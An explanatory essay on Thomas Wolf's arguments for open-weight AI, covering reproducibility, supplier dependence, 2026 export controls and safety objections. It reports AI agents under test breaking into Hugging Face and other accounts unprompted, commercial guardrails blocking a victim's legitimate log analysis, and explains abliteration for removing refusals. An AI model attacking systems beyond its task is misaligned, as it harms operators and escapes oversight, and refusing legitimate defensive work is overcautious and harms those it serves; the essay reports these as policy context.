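# Thomas Wolf's case for open-weight AI models and open science

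## What Wolf wants published: weights, data and training recipes

Thomas Wolf, a French physicist and former patent attorney, is co-founder and chief science officer of Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing AI models. He argues in talks, posts and interviews that developers should publish their models so that anyone can download, run and change them. He also wants them to publish the data and methods used to produce those models. Many leading AI companies do neither, partly for commercial reasons and partly because some of their staff think open release is dangerous. Wolf's arguments against them concern how science works and who ends up controlling the technology.

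Wolf studied at the École Polytechnique, worked on laser-plasma physics at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and took a doctorate on superconducting materials in Paris, according to his biography for the Panathenea festival. He said in Snorkel AI's *Productionizing ML Research With Thomas Wolf* (2021) that experiments could take four years, which was too slow for him, so he took a law degree and spent five years as a patent attorney. Around 2015 some of his clients were start-ups working on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, and he recognised the mathematics from statistical physics. Julien Chaumond then invited him to build the science team of Hugging Face, which the two men and Clément Delangue founded in New York in 2016 to make a chatbot for teenagers. The chatbot did not last. Wolf recalled in *Why Open Source AI Beats Big Tech* (2026) that in November 2018 he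 and a small team in Brussels wrote software that let other researchers use Google's language model BERT. The software spread quickly and grew into Transformers, a library that gives programmers one simple way to load and run many models, and the company rebuilt itself around sharing them. Its site, the Hub, now holds models, datasets and demonstrations from companies, universities and hobbyists. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company.

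A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a short program that uses them. Training sets the weights. The computer shows the model some text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further, but they can't read the training data, the text used to train the model, from the weights. The training recipe is the mixture of data sources, the code, the settings and the order of steps that another team would need to make the model again.

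The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so everyone else has to use the model through a paid or free service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and much of what companies advertise as "open source" is only open-weight. A fully open model also comes with its data, code and a complete account of how it was made. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) propose grading releases on two scales that they think the word "open" conflates. Completeness measures how many of 17 components the developer releases, including datasets, the code that prepared them and the code for the tests. Openness measures whether the licences let people use each component freely, so a developer can do well on one scale and badly on the other.

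### One test score, three levels of release

Suppose a company announces that its new model correctly answers 450 of the 500 questions in a public mathematics test. If the model is closed, an outsider can only test it through the company's service. Hidden instructions or filters may affect the answers there, and the company may replace the model next month. With the weights, the outsider can run the test on a fixed copy. If the score is 450 again, the company reported it honestly, but the outsider still can't tell whether the model can do mathematics or its training data included the answers. People post public test questions online, and those pages end up in training data.

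With the data, the outsider can search the training text for the 500 questions, and finds 200 of them. The model got 198 of those right, and 252 of the other 300, which is 84 percent. Its score on questions it was not trained on is therefore six points below the headline score. Some doubt remains, because a text search misses reworded or translated questions, and the 200 leaked questions may have been easier.

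With the recipe, the outsider can delete the leaked questions and train the model again with everything else unchanged. The new model gets 425 questions right, or 85 percent, so the leak had added about five points. In another run, they also leave out a collection of worked solutions that the company had added late in training, and the score drops to 60 percent. They now know what made the model good at mathematics, which is more useful to the next researcher than the original score. Two runs of the same recipe seldom match exactly, so a careful team would repeat each run, and every full run costs roughly what the company paid to train the original model.

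### Wolf's argument

Wolf traces his interest in open science to his doctorate. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the “App Store” for Robots*, he recalled that Soviet physicists had done much of the best work on superconductors, and that he had to track it down in old Soviet journals, some of it still in Russian. Computer science seemed to solve this problem, because its papers were in English and anyone could read them for free. But when he tried to reproduce a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the attempt failed. People publish what they want to publish, he said, but "they don't really give you all the tricks of the trade".

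That story contains two independent arguments. The first is about reproducibility. If nobody outside a laboratory can repeat a result, nobody can tell a real advance from a lucky run or leaked test data. Wolf applied this to data in 2021, when he told Snorkel AI that researchers need to trace what happens to a dataset as well as to a model. The second argument is about access to research. Wolf compares giving people a model to giving them a fish, and explaining how to train one to teaching them to fish. He would like anyone to be able to learn how to train an AI model from a book, as they can learn general relativity.

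One failed replication of a paper Wolf does not name would prove little by itself, but White and colleagues describe the same problem on a wider scale. Outsiders often cannot reproduce the test results that developers report, even for open models, because the developers disclose too little about how they ran the tests. Few developers disclose whether their guardrails alter a model's inputs or outputs.

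Wolf also ties openness to trust. He told the World Economic Forum's Radio Davos podcast in 2023 that you don't have to believe an open model's makers, because you can audit the model yourself, read how they made it and examine the training data. He compared a closed model to a car with a locked bonnet. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued in the same episode that an in-depth technical view does not help ordinary members of the public, who need to understand the building blocks well enough to ask good questions and assert their rights. She is probably right, but people who never inspect a model can still benefit when independent experts are able to, just as drivers who never look at their engine benefit when an independent mechanic can.

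Wolf also openly states a commercial motive. He told Sequoia Capital that if Hugging Face teaches people to train good models, they will put those models on the Hub and the company will have better content to offer. He therefore speaks for a company that gains from every release, including releases that do little for science, though this does not make his argument wrong.

Wolf's ideal is full publication, but he is also happy when a company releases only the weights. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Challenging the Average With Open-Source AI* (2025), he said Hugging Face had decided to share "all the data, all the recipe, all the knowledge" of its own work at the same time. He asks less of others. In *AI of the Hurricane* (2025), a conversation at the Slush conference with Robin Rombach of the image-model company Black Forest Labs, he described good open-source practice as an ongoing habit: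 regular updates, smaller and faster versions, a post on how the team trained the model, and a dataset for fine-tuning, which means further training for a particular task. He did not list the full training data. He also spoke warmly of Rombach's company, which keeps its best model to itself, offers a second as open weights and gives a third away under a permissive licence. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, he was delighted to have the company back.

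### From BigScience to the training playbooks

Wolf's largest attempt at the ideal was BigScience, a research workshop that began in April 2021 to build a large language model in public. MIT Technology Review describes him as its initiator and senior chair. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations. Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French government subsidised their time on the public supercomputer Jean Zay. In 2022 they released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience let outsiders take part from the start, including in the work on its training dataset, ROOTS, whereas most teams develop an open model in private and invite the public in afterwards.

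BLOOM's licence, one of the OpenRAIL family, lets anyone download and alter the model but forbids a list of harmful uses, and people who pass on an altered version must pass on the prohibitions too. White and colleagues therefore class BLOOM as "source-available" rather than open. They count GPT-J, a model from the volunteer group EleutherAI, as open because its licence sets no such limits. Such prohibitions may not survive in practice. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) linked adapted models to their parents across 1.86 million models on the Hub. They found that licences drift from restrictive towards permissive as people adapt models, at times against the terms of the parent's licence.

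BLOOM is now obsolete as a working model, but later projects have continued its method. Marin, a newer project that Linåker and colleagues discuss, opens its whole research process from the first day, and outside programmers propose and review changes as they would for ordinary open-source software. Hugging Face went on to much smaller models. Its 2025 model SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights, about a sixtieth of BLOOM's total.

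In 2024 Hugging Face also released FineWeb, a dataset of English web text with about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Wolf's RAISE Summit biography lists it among the projects through which he has pushed for open science. The text came from 96 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies public pages. The team first excluded web addresses on a blocklist, extracted the readable text from each page's code, and dropped pages that a classifier did not recognise as English. It then used rules to remove pages with signs of low quality, such as heavy repetition. Finally, it deleted near-duplicates and masked e-mail and IP addresses.

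These steps are easy to understand, but it is hard to know which rules help. To find out, the team did on a small scale what the outsider in the mathematics example did. It trained pairs of models with fewer than two billion weights each, identical except for the data, and kept the rule whose model scored better on standard tests. Counterintuitively, removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once brought almost no benefit, while removing them within each snapshot separately worked well. Wolf found this kind of practical knowledge missing from the DeepMind paper, and a list of the final steps would not have explained it. Wolf says that the developers of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, report using FineWeb.

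The Open-R1 project shows how much is missing when a developer publishes weights and a paper but no data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek described its method in a paper but did not release its training data or code. Within days a team at Hugging Face set out to rebuild them in three stages. The first was to have R1 write out solutions to many problems and train smaller models on them. The second was to reconstruct the reinforcement learning, a phase in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the attempts that reach the right answer, and the third was to run the whole sequence from a base model. By May 2025 the team had finished the first stage and published the solutions as datasets. That stage took a skilled and well-equipped group about four months, even with a detailed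 paper to follow. Open-R1 is Hugging Face's work more than Wolf's own, and his RAISE Summit biography does not list it.

That biography does list the Ultra-Scale Playbook, a book-length 2025 guide to training models on up to a thousand GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. A large model does not fit on one chip, and training it on one would take far too long, so engineers divide the work. They can give each chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the text, split the big multiplications inside each layer across chips, or place different layers on different chips. Each choice makes the chips wait for one another in a different way, and a bad combination leaves expensive hardware idle. Large laboratories learn this by experience, and research papers tend to leave it out. A second guide, the Smol Training Playbook, followed in October 2025 and described the training of SmolLM3,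 including the decisions that went wrong.

### Who can use a published recipe

Few people can rerun the recipe for a large model, because training from scratch is the most expensive stage. BigScience needed a state supercomputer to do it. In the 14 projects whose developers Linåker and colleagues interviewed, a selected few did the early work, and participation widened only after release, when outsiders could fine-tune the model, test it or shrink it to run on cheaper machines. IBM's Granite 3.1 is a typical case in the data of Laufer and colleagues. Of its 18 direct descendants on the Hub, 13 are compressed copies and five are fine-tuned versions. People made all 18 from the weights, without needing IBM's data or recipe.

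Someone who cannot repeat a whole training run can still learn from a recipe. The FineWeb team chose its rules by testing them on small models, and a university group can run experiments of that size. Rombach's career is an encouraging example. He and his colleagues developed latent diffusion, a way of generating images in compressed form, at a German university where, he says, they had only very small GPUs, and the shortage pushed them towards an efficient method. Turning it into Stable Diffusion, the model that made them famous, took a partnership with Stability AI. Published recipes probably help groups in the middle most: universities with some computing time, start-ups and national research projects. They also help rich competitors such as Alibaba. An individual with a laptop can learn from reading them, as from a physics textbook, and Wolf would say that this was always the point. The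 biography of him in MIT Sloan Management Review describes his aim modestly, as lowering the gap between universities and industrial laboratories.

A bigger problem for the argument from reproducibility is that most open models come with very little of what an outsider would need to reproduce them. White and colleagues found in 2024 that most developers released only a model's design and final weights, and usually withheld the data from initial training or from users' feedback. Documentation is also thin. Only 67 percent of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined have a model card, the page on which a developer is supposed to describe how a model was made, its uses and its limits. The median card is 238 words long, and cards grow shorter and more formulaic as people adapt one model from another. In the mathematics example, an outsider with a typical model from the Hub could rerun the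 test but get no further. Wolf's scientific argument is strong for SmolLM3 and for OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of fully open models, but much weaker for the open-weight models he also celebrates, which he has to defend mainly with his other arguments.

Some developers withhold their data to stay ahead of competitors, while others may have no right to share it. A court could allow a developer to train on a copyrighted page but forbid it from republishing that page. Publication also lets authors check whether their books are in the collection, which helps them but gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to refuse. Wolf, who practised intellectual property law, told the World Economic Forum in 2023 that the questions about data were even more important than those about the models. When the interviewer asked who owns a picture generated by an AI model, he answered that "nothing's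 clear". Two years later, Linåker and colleagues still listed copyright in training data and European privacy law among the difficulties that open projects have to manage.

Privacy may be a harder problem than copyright, since money can often settle a copyright claim. Web text is full of names, addresses and things that people regret having posted. FineWeb's masking catches e-mail and IP addresses because they follow regular patterns, but a paragraph about somebody's illness doesn't. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dataset, its publisher cannot remove anyone's details from all the copies. Users' conversations with chatbots are riskier still, but they are among the most useful material for improving a model.

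The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has a compromise definition for AI that asks for the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. A developer can also publish a list of web addresses and the filtering code so that others can collect the pages, although some of those pages will have changed or vanished. Publishing a description or a list respects the rights of the people in the data better than a full release would. But an outsider needs the training text itself, rather than a description of it, to check whether it included those 500 mathematics questions.

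## Concentration of power, dependence on suppliers and resilience

Wolf's other main argument applies even if a developer releases only the weights, without the training data or the recipe. People and companies will come to depend on AI much as they now depend on the internet. A few firms control access to the best models, and any of them can have an outage, go bankrupt, change its terms or receive a government order to cut users off. A downloaded copy keeps working in all these cases, because it is on the user's own disk and any computer with enough memory can run it.

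Wolf predicts that users will depend on AI suppliers, and he says that copies of open models spread over many machines protect against this. He mostly takes the concentration of power for granted. When he made the argument in January 2025, he asked readers to imagine an internet whose traffic all passed through one company's data centres, but this thought experiment is not evidence about the AI market. He also assumes that users can get suitable hardware, that an open model will be good enough for their work, and that someone will keep releasing new ones.

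His TED talk, *What if AI just works*, applies the same idea to everyday life. It describes models running on people's own phones and laptops, often offline, instead of in distant data centres. He adds that if the team that made a model moves on, other companies, groups or individuals can fix and adapt it. This is only partly true, because outsiders can fine-tune the model but can't build its successor without the recipe.

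### The reply to Amodei on DeepSeek

Wolf made the case at greatest length in a reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models. DeepSeek had just released R1, and Nvidia's share price had dropped by about 17 percent. Amodei thought the release made US limits on selling advanced chips to China more important, as he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

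Amodei first argued that DeepSeek's low costs were normal. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, so a laboratory matching the leading US models about a year later should spend only a third or a quarter as much. He judged DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, to be about a factor of two worse than those models on the same scale. Together, these estimates implied that a cost about eight times lower would have been on trend. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on the training run, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of US models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

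The policy argument rests on the point that companies spend such savings on training still better models, so total spending keeps rising. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers can hide a few tens of thousands of chips but would struggle to hide a million. If China obtained millions anyway, he feared that it could put more talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If it did not, the United States and its allies would be ahead, perhaps for a long time, because AI systems can help to make better AI systems. He did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but he was worried about the authoritarian government they answer to.

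Wolf found Dario Amodei's essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" "quite painful to read", although he admired Anthropic and used Claude for complex coding. His post is preserved in an audio reading, *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*. He objected first to the evidence. Amodei relied mostly on Anthropic's unpublished internal tests and compared DeepSeek's published training cost with a vague figure of his own. After reading the essay, Wolf was less convinced of Anthropic's lead.

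This was a fair complaint about the essay, although Amodei did also mention external tests without listing them. Outsiders can now make their own comparison. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a public index of test scores and found that R1 reached a level that a closed model had first reached 130 days earlier. That is shorter than Amodei's seven to ten months, but he was describing V3, and he accepted that R1 performed similarly to OpenAI's o1. Wolf also does not mention that questions from private tests are less likely to leak into training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, so some of Anthropic's unpublished lead may have been real.

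Wolf's second objection was that Amodei described a race between two nations but ignored that anyone could download DeepSeek's model. Wolf said the arms race comparison could have made sense if both companies' models had been closed. But a firm in Europe, Africa or South America could run DeepSeek's model without sending data to China, and people around the world had already published several hundred adapted versions on the Hugging Face Hub. Hugging Face was also rebuilding the unpublished parts through its Open-R1 project.

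Amodei could accept all of this and still want the chip controls. His argument is about who can train and run the next, much larger models, and a free copy of R1 doesn't give anyone a million chips. DeepSeek could also withhold the weights of its next model. Wolf's point is stronger against the idea that every good Chinese model is a loss for everyone else. When a laboratory publishes a model's weights, its competitors get them too, so the model adds much less to its country's lead than it would if the weights were secret.

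Wolf then turned to resilience, which he thought people discussed too little. He compared a future failure of AI services to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 "magnified a million fold". In that outage, a faulty software update stopped computers around the world. He said open source has other advantages, such as privacy, control and shared training costs, but resilience will probably matter most in the long run. Many independent providers can run the same open model, and small models can run on a user's own device.

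A company that fears outages can protect itself without open weights by keeping accounts with two closed suppliers and switching when one fails. This works as long as the failures are independent, and a broken data centre at one company usually doesn't affect the other. It works less well if the same government can give orders to both.

### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released two closed models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable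 5* (2026). Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls (*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what led to the order and what followed. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and it trained a new filter to block the technique. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly 19 days after the order.

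The episode confirmed the part of Wolf's argument that had looked most hypothetical in 2025, when he wrote about outages rather than governments. One letter to one company ended access for all its customers worldwide within hours, which would have been impossible with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A second American supplier might not have been a safe alternative, because Washington also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Commerce Department can still restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

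The damage was modest, however. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few customers can have built much on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, and most users could go back to the one they had used the week before. An order that covered all of a supplier's models, or all American models, after years of use would be a much harder test. Hospitals and public agencies outside the United States have more reason to prepare for that than an American start-up does.

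Firms can also change the terms without government involvement. At about the same time, Anthropic drew criticism for a policy that could worsen a model's answers without notice when the user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy, but customers of a closed service have few ways to detect such a change, and people who run their own copy of a model don't face it.

In June, Wolf posted about "civilizational resilience" and, in a separate post, about a biotech founder moving 90 percent of the firm's AI tools to open models. The second post illustrates the reaction Wolf would expect, but it covers only one company. A count of firms that switched, and of those that later switched back, would be much better evidence.

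### Dependence on a few Chinese developers

A firm that leaves American suppliers for open models will often end up with a Chinese supplier. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the Hub, the largest share of any country. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* covers only 2025 downloads of models in their first year, and gives shares of 44.2 percent for China and 27.9 percent for the United States. The American share was above 60 percent at the end of 2022.

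In autumn 2026, most of the Hub's most popular open models still came from Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's Fall 2026 report. People have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that US organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, as 华尔街见闻 (2026) reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer report.

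*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop behind these numbers. Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge little, so many people adopt their models, and wide adoption leads to improvements that attract more users. On this account, openness is a business and industrial strategy that a developer can drop when it is no longer profitable.

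People who download Alibaba's weights still depend on Alibaba less than users of Anthropic's service depend on Anthropic. If Alibaba stopped publishing tomorrow, every existing copy of Qwen would go on working, and its users could keep adapting it. They would lose the next version, though, and that would soon begin to matter. By Raschka's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when it was released on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared in those 29 days. Open weights therefore protect users well against a sudden loss of access, but much less well against a slow decline in supply. To fix that, Wolf would need several strong developers of open models in several countries, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is only a start.

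### Capability and hardware

Raschka estimates how far open models trail closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was about six months behind. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The method excludes unreleased models that laboratories use internally, so open models are probably further behind the best systems in existence.

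Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and Hugging Face's autumn report gives a range of two to five months. The gap is wider for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model matched what closed models could do at least six months earlier.

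How much this weakens Wolf's case depends on what he wants open models to do. A model three months behind the best is an excellent backup for nearly all work, but it is less reassuring as a check on concentrated power. If Amodei is right that a short lead can grow because AI helps to build better AI, the leading firm could gain a great deal in three months, and free copies of older models would not stop it.

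Hardware is a more practical obstacle. The largest Chinese open model that 华尔街见闻 mentions has 2.78 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes. A common type of data-centre GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 of them to hold the model. Wolf's picture of AI on a laptop fits a model like SmolLM3, which would need about 1.5 gigabytes at the same compression. Downloads reflect this. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads in the Hub's history, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. Many of the small models do a narrow job such as sorting text and could not replace Fable 5.

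Users can avoid the cost by renting. Several companies can host the same open model, so a customer who falls out with one host can move to another without changing models, which is impossible with a closed model. Renting is also often cheap. The autumn report lists the open GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million tokens of output, against $50 for Claude Fable 5. But a customer who rents depends on the host's data centres and on the few companies that make the chips. The Hub, from which most people download their models, is also one company's site, and Nvidia, the largest of those chip makers, has agreed to buy it. An outage there would not affect existing copies, but it would make new ones harder to find.

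### A ban, or a research commons

Governments could also forbid open models. A week after the order to Anthropic, Lambert and Xu warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that further American rules might restrict open models, by accident or on purpose. They argued that this would hurt US start-ups, many of which build on Chinese weights because they can't afford closed services, and push other countries further towards Chinese models. The worry grew in July, after OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter against a ban, and that OpenAI and Google signed later. Anthropic did not sign. By September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

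A ban could not erase copies that people have already downloaded, but most of the users Wolf has in mind are companies and public bodies, which obey the law. Hosts would withdraw the models, insurers and auditors would object to them, and developers would stop releasing new ones. An institution that has the weights can keep using them without anyone's permission if the supplier fails, but it can only do so openly if the government allows it.

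Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, shares Wolf's fear of concentrated power but proposes a different remedy. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people to make cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs". His main concern is that most scientists can do frontier research only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories, because training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons, where researchers from many institutions would share computing power, staff and access to the best models. He concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but suggests that its researchers might, because of scarcity, turn to designs and safety methods that those companies overlook.

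Konwinski's proposal addresses the main weakness in Wolf's argument, which is that publishing one model's weights doesn't fund the next model. That money now comes from companies such as Alibaba and Amazon, which can stop publishing at any time. A commons with a public budget would have a lasting reason to continue. Wolf has already run something similar on a small scale with BigScience, which built BLOOM. But BLOOM was one model, and a commons would have to fund a new one every few months to keep Wolf's users supplied.

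## Safety objections to open release and Wolf's replies

Wolf thinks open weights make societies more resilient because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer or a government later decides. Critics of open release object to the same property because, if a model turns out to be good at breaking into computers or designing pathogens, the people who want it for that purpose will have copies that nobody can switch off.

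### Guardrails, monitoring and recall

Companies that offer closed models usually train them to refuse certain requests and also run separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous-looking questions and answers. The classifiers stay on the company's servers, so someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without them. The tendency to refuse is in the weights, but users can weaken it by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", which finds the pattern of activity inside the model that goes with refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Both methods cost very little compared with training a model.

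Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the Hub held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Hugging Face removed one that its maker advertised for cyberattacks, but many others were still there in November. Most are probably too weak to help with a serious attack, since most models on the Hub are small, but people can remove a strong model's safeguards in the same way.

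The second difficulty is monitoring. A company that hosts a model can notice that a customer keeps asking for attack code, close the account and call the police. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it on their own machines, and can't recall it either. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours in June 2026, trained a new filter and put the model back. A developer that found a similar problem in an open model could replace the download with a safer version, but people who had already downloaded the old one could keep using it.

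Yoav Artzi, an academic whose own research relies on open models, accepts part of this case. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, he concedes that guardrails on closed models are not foolproof, but compares them to keeping a pistol in a locked cabinet instead of out on a table. He adds that a victim can hold the company behind a closed model liable.

### Amodei's position

Amodei, whose essay on chip controls Wolf had criticised in 2025, explained his view of open weights in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said a ban would not affect the people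 it was meant to stop because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei's main fear, as in the 2025 essay, is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States in AI, whether or not it publishes its models' weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. His second concern is misuse by criminals or terrorists, together with faulty alignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. For these two risks, he thinks open models may be more dangerous than closed ones because of the problems with guardrails, monitoring and recall described above.

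Amodei proposes to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one. He also wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, and would exempt weaker models such as those from universities and start-ups. The tests would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree, at least on biological weapons, because it has as much reason to fear them as anyone.

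The statement was partly a reply to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July against a ban. Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he rejected two claims he found in the letter, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

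Wolf could accept most of this, because mandatory testing leaves room for open release. But an open model would have to meet a higher standard than a closed one, because its developer cannot correct what the testers miss once the weights are public. Testers would also need to try the model with its refusals removed, because some users will remove them. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. If its developer were barred from publishing the weights, testing would amount to a ban on some open models, although one based on evidence about each model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a more graduated system, in which evaluators would decide, for each level of capability, whether a developer can safely release the weights under current conditions. Safety institutes would exchange information with bodies such as the international chemical weapons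 organisation.

Better training methods could make the decision easier. Amodei mentions modular training research by AE Studio and Anthropic as a promising way to make open models safer. If a developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of the published weights, instead of training the model to withhold it, an attacker would gain much less by removing the model's refusals. Someone with the right data might still be able to train the knowledge back in.

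### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that an open release adds to what already exists. A dangerous model can add little if people could already do the same harm by other means. Suppose that 1,000 people want to break into company networks, and that 20 of them would succeed with today's search engines, hacking software and open models. If a developer releases a new open model and 22 succeed, the marginal risk is two break-ins, even if all 22 intruders used the new model. If companies also use the model to close holes that five of the intruders would have needed, the total falls to 17, and the release has made people safer.

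Measuring marginal risk has a weakness when developers release models one after another. Ten releases that each add two break-ins would raise the total from 20 to 40, yet each would look harmless compared with the one before. Regulators who use this method therefore also need to compare each release with a fixed baseline.

The comparison should also include existing closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. An open model that matches a closed one adds little for an attacker who can already trick the closed model into helping, though it adds a good deal for everyone else. But the lag also gives defenders time to use the closed model to find and repair flaws before an equally capable one is free to download.

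That head start is very useful in software, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, although many companies take much longer. It is far less useful in biology if Amodei is right that a defence takes years. The same gap between open and closed models could therefore be long enough to make release acceptable for software risks but much too short for biological ones.

### The July 2026 intrusion

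Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know which model the agents ran on, and thought it could be either a closed model with its guardrails bypassed or an unrestricted open one.

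Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had run on its models. It had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure the most they could do, it had reduced their tendency to refuse and turned off the classifiers it uses in public products. The models attacked Hugging Face while searching for the answers to the test, though no person had told them to attack it.

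Hugging Face's investigators first sent the logs to leading commercial AI models to work out what the intruder had done, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. With the model's help, they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually take days.

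OpenAI shut down the prototype and gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted cybersecurity users. In its review, OpenAI found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the intrusion. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. The developer of an open model could do this only with the copies it runs itself. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting requirement covers only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the intrusion.

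Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with more than 40 companies and other organisations to build open tools for defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as mostly a lobbying effort to present open models as safety tools while the government considers limits on them.

### What Wolf concluded

Wolf responded on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, in a post that WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes. He wrote that "defenders need wide access to near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes", and contrasted this with a closed programme in which defenders have to apply and wait for approval. He also thanked OpenAI for its transparency and said that access to capable AI matters as much for responding to threats as for innovation.

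In a BBC radio interview, he called the intrusion "a wake up call" and said many companies had not realised how much the situation had changed. He expected such attacks to become common, according to it-daily's *Chinese Open Source Models*.

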